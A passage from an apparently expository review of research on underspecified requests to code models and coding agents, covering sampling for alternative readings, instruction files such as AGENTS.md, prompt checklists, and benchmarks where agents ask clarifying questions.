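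Taking more samples can reveal a second reading only if the model sometimes produces it, and a rare reading takes many samples to find. If the model gives the second reading a quarter of the time, ten samples will miss it about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). If it gives that reading once in a hundred attempts, about 300 samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it. The researchers estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

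This also limits methods that ask clarifying questions only when a model's programs disagree. In a simulation, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs differed, and a second model that knew the intended program answered. Success on the incomplete MBPP tasks rose from 33% to 51%, compared with 76% with the original descriptions. On 32% of the incomplete tasks, the model gave a wrong program without asking a question. When it did ask, the question could be about the wrong detail, because it came from differences between the model's own programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists.

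### Removing a detail from a programming problem

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) found in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* that missing details don't always make results worse. They tested ten models on two sets of programming problems. HumanEval has short descriptions of a sentence or two, sometimes with an example. LiveCodeBench has competition problems with a full description, constraints, an input format and several worked examples.

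Removing one requirement lowered the success rate by an average of 11.8 points on HumanEval but only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. Replacing precise words and names with vaguer ones lowered it by 7.1 points on HumanEval and 0.2 points on LiveCodeBench. In the longer LiveCodeBench problems, the worked examples or the input format often still implied the missing requirement.

Removing a requirement lowered LiveCodeBench scores only slightly on average, but it changed the results on many individual problems. On average, a model went from wrong to right on 29 problems and from right to wrong on 39. GPT-5-mini, one of the two strongest models, dropped the most, from 52.5% to 48.5%.

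The researchers read through these cases to find out why some programs improved. In 39% of them, the deleted line seemed to have led the model to read its input in the wrong format. In 35%, it seemed to have suggested a familiar method that didn't fit the problem. For example, one problem is to find the length of the shortest trip that visits every city on a road network. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between two cities. When the problem included a line saying that a road could be up to 10⁹ long, the model subtracted the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. Without that line, it used the right formula.

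These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading the code afterwards. Almost any change to a prompt will turn some borderline failures into successes and some successes into failures. Akli and colleagues found 27 problems on which removing a requirement helped at least two models, and they take this as a sign that something in the original wording was misleading. But about 30 problems would have met that condition if each model's improvements had been spread across problems at random. Vaguer wording helped at least two models on 69 problems, compared with about 58 expected by chance. The study is therefore good evidence that models can still write correct code when a detailed description is missing a line, but much weaker evidence that less detail makes better code.

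### Instruction files for coding agents

Over 60,000 public software projects now include a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells coding agents how the project is organised and how to work on it. An agent reads the file along with every request, so it is a good place for information that users forget to mention.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether files such as AGENTS.md help four agents complete real coding tasks. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5% and raised costs by 20% on one set of tasks, and lowered the success rate by 2% and raised costs by 23% on another. Files written by the projects' own developers raised the success rate by 2.4%. None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

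The agents were certainly reading the files, because they used a tool named uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which explains the higher costs. But the project overviews that most of the files contained didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner, since an agent can see how a project is organised by looking through it.

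The result is limited evidence about incomplete requests because of how the researchers prepared the tasks. Many of the original descriptions were too vague to test, so for tasks from projects with developers' files, a model rewrote each description as a detailed specification averaging 212 words. These specifications supplied most of the missing information that a file might have provided. The tests also checked only whether the code worked, so they could miss violations of project conventions that may matter to developers.

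A smaller study had a similar result. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 17 tasks from three projects, with and without context files. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of attempts without the files and 56% with them, while Codex succeeded in 59% without them and 57% with them. When the agents narrowly failed, the cause was usually a bug or a poor design choice, which no description of the project would have prevented. With so few tasks, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

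One file usefully warned that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, which an agent could not easily see. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner. This result comes from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri hadn't planned. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) links the files to faster work and fewer tokens, so the broader evidence on time and token use is mixed.

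Even a measured benefit may not come from the rules' content. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones in one experiment, and that most of the gains in another came from rules that name a specific command or file path.

### When more detail helps

The results are fairly consistent if a detail's value depends on how much it adds to the other information available to the model. A name such as "tranexamic acid" or the exact branch to delete settles a choice that the agent couldn't settle by looking around. A list of a project's folders is redundant because the agent would find them anyway, and so is a constraint that the worked examples already imply. Redundant details still use tokens and attention, and Yang and colleagues found that models follow each requirement less reliably as the list of requirements gets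 longer.

Outdated details are the clearest example of details that mislead. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex worked from an instruction file that no longer matched the code. The agents followed the file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4% to 91%. Agents can check a file against the code, but they apparently need a reason to do so. These results resemble the theory's upper limit on the value of descriptions that may be wrong.

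A user who can't include everything should therefore start with the exact target, the scope and the correct technical terms. Format preferences seem to matter less in research questions, perhaps because, as Yang and colleagues found, models often guess them correctly.

### Guidelines on what to include

People often don't know which details a model needs. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) describes a method for generating checklists of these details for particular kinds of task. The method starts with solved examples. One model rewrites an incomplete request according to a draft checklist, and a second model tries to answer the rewritten request. The method then revises the checklist to raise the second model's score. The finished checklist for programming tasks includes the order of the parameters, whether the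 function may change its input and whether the output must keep the original order.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4.1-mini. The last column shows how often it declined to answer the incomplete request.

| Task | Incomplete request | Rewritten without checklist | Rewritten with checklist | Complete request | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1.1 | 8.9 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 94.6 |
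| Exam mathematics | 24.8 | 54.6 | 89.1 | 94.1 | 57.4 |
| Medical questions | 87.7 | 74.9 | 90.4 | 98.6 | 2.1 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 33.9 | 49.7 | 87.6 | 77.0 | 0.0 |

The checklists recovered most of the loss in mathematics and raised the programming score above its level before the loss. Ordinary prompt optimisers raised the programming score to 38% at most. They improve the general instructions but can't supply the information missing from an individual request, which has to come from someone who has it.

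These gains are probably larger than real users would see. The model that rewrote the requests was given the correct answer, as a stand-in for what a user knows. The researchers rejected rewrites that copied too much of the answer, but they acknowledge that their checks can miss a paraphrase. In programming, the rewritten requests even led to better results than the complete ones. Richter and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the benchmark's descriptions. The example of the largest whole number makes that likely, but some leaked answers would have the same effect. Nobody has yet tested the checklists with real users.

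### Models that ask

The last column of that table shows that models notice some kinds of gaps more often than others. GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer 95% of the incomplete school mathematics problems and none of the incomplete programming tasks. A sum with a number missing has no answer, but a model can still write a program that runs from a vague description. The agents could also answer the research questions without the missing details, which may be why they so rarely asked about them.

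A checklist can also help the model ask the user for missing information. Richter and colleagues put theirs in the model's instructions, and after up to ten rounds of questions, success rose by about 33 points on the incomplete programming tasks and 14 points on school mathematics. Asking only when sampled programs disagreed had gained about 18 points on incomplete MBPP tasks. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a checklist has the advantage that it can prompt the model to ask about a detail even when all its programs agree on it.

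*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied larger software tasks by shortening 500 reports of software problems and letting models question a simulated user who had the full report. Asking questions raised success by up to 74% compared with working from the short report. With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it achieved when given the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. However, this comparison required the models to ask questions. Without an explicit prompt to interact, they didn't ask, and most were poor at telling complete reports from shortened ones.

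Each question takes up the user's time, so the model has to choose which ones to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) has the model write programs for the different answers a user might give, and keeps a question only if those programs behave differently. In the terms of the theory, it discards questions whose answers would give the model no information about the output. The user also has to be able to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) compares questions about software problems and finds that the answerable ones more often refer to things the user can look at, such as logs, warnings and files.

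The most recent benchmark, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent must first question a simulated client, then build the software with no further contact. GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%.

In a separate run from the same conversation, each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% and the two Claude models about 84%, so even after asking the client questions, the best agents still misunderstood or missed some requirements. Across nine models, these scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the success rates. Better understanding probably leads to better software, but stronger models are likely to be better at both, so the correlation can't show how many failures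 came from misunderstanding the client.
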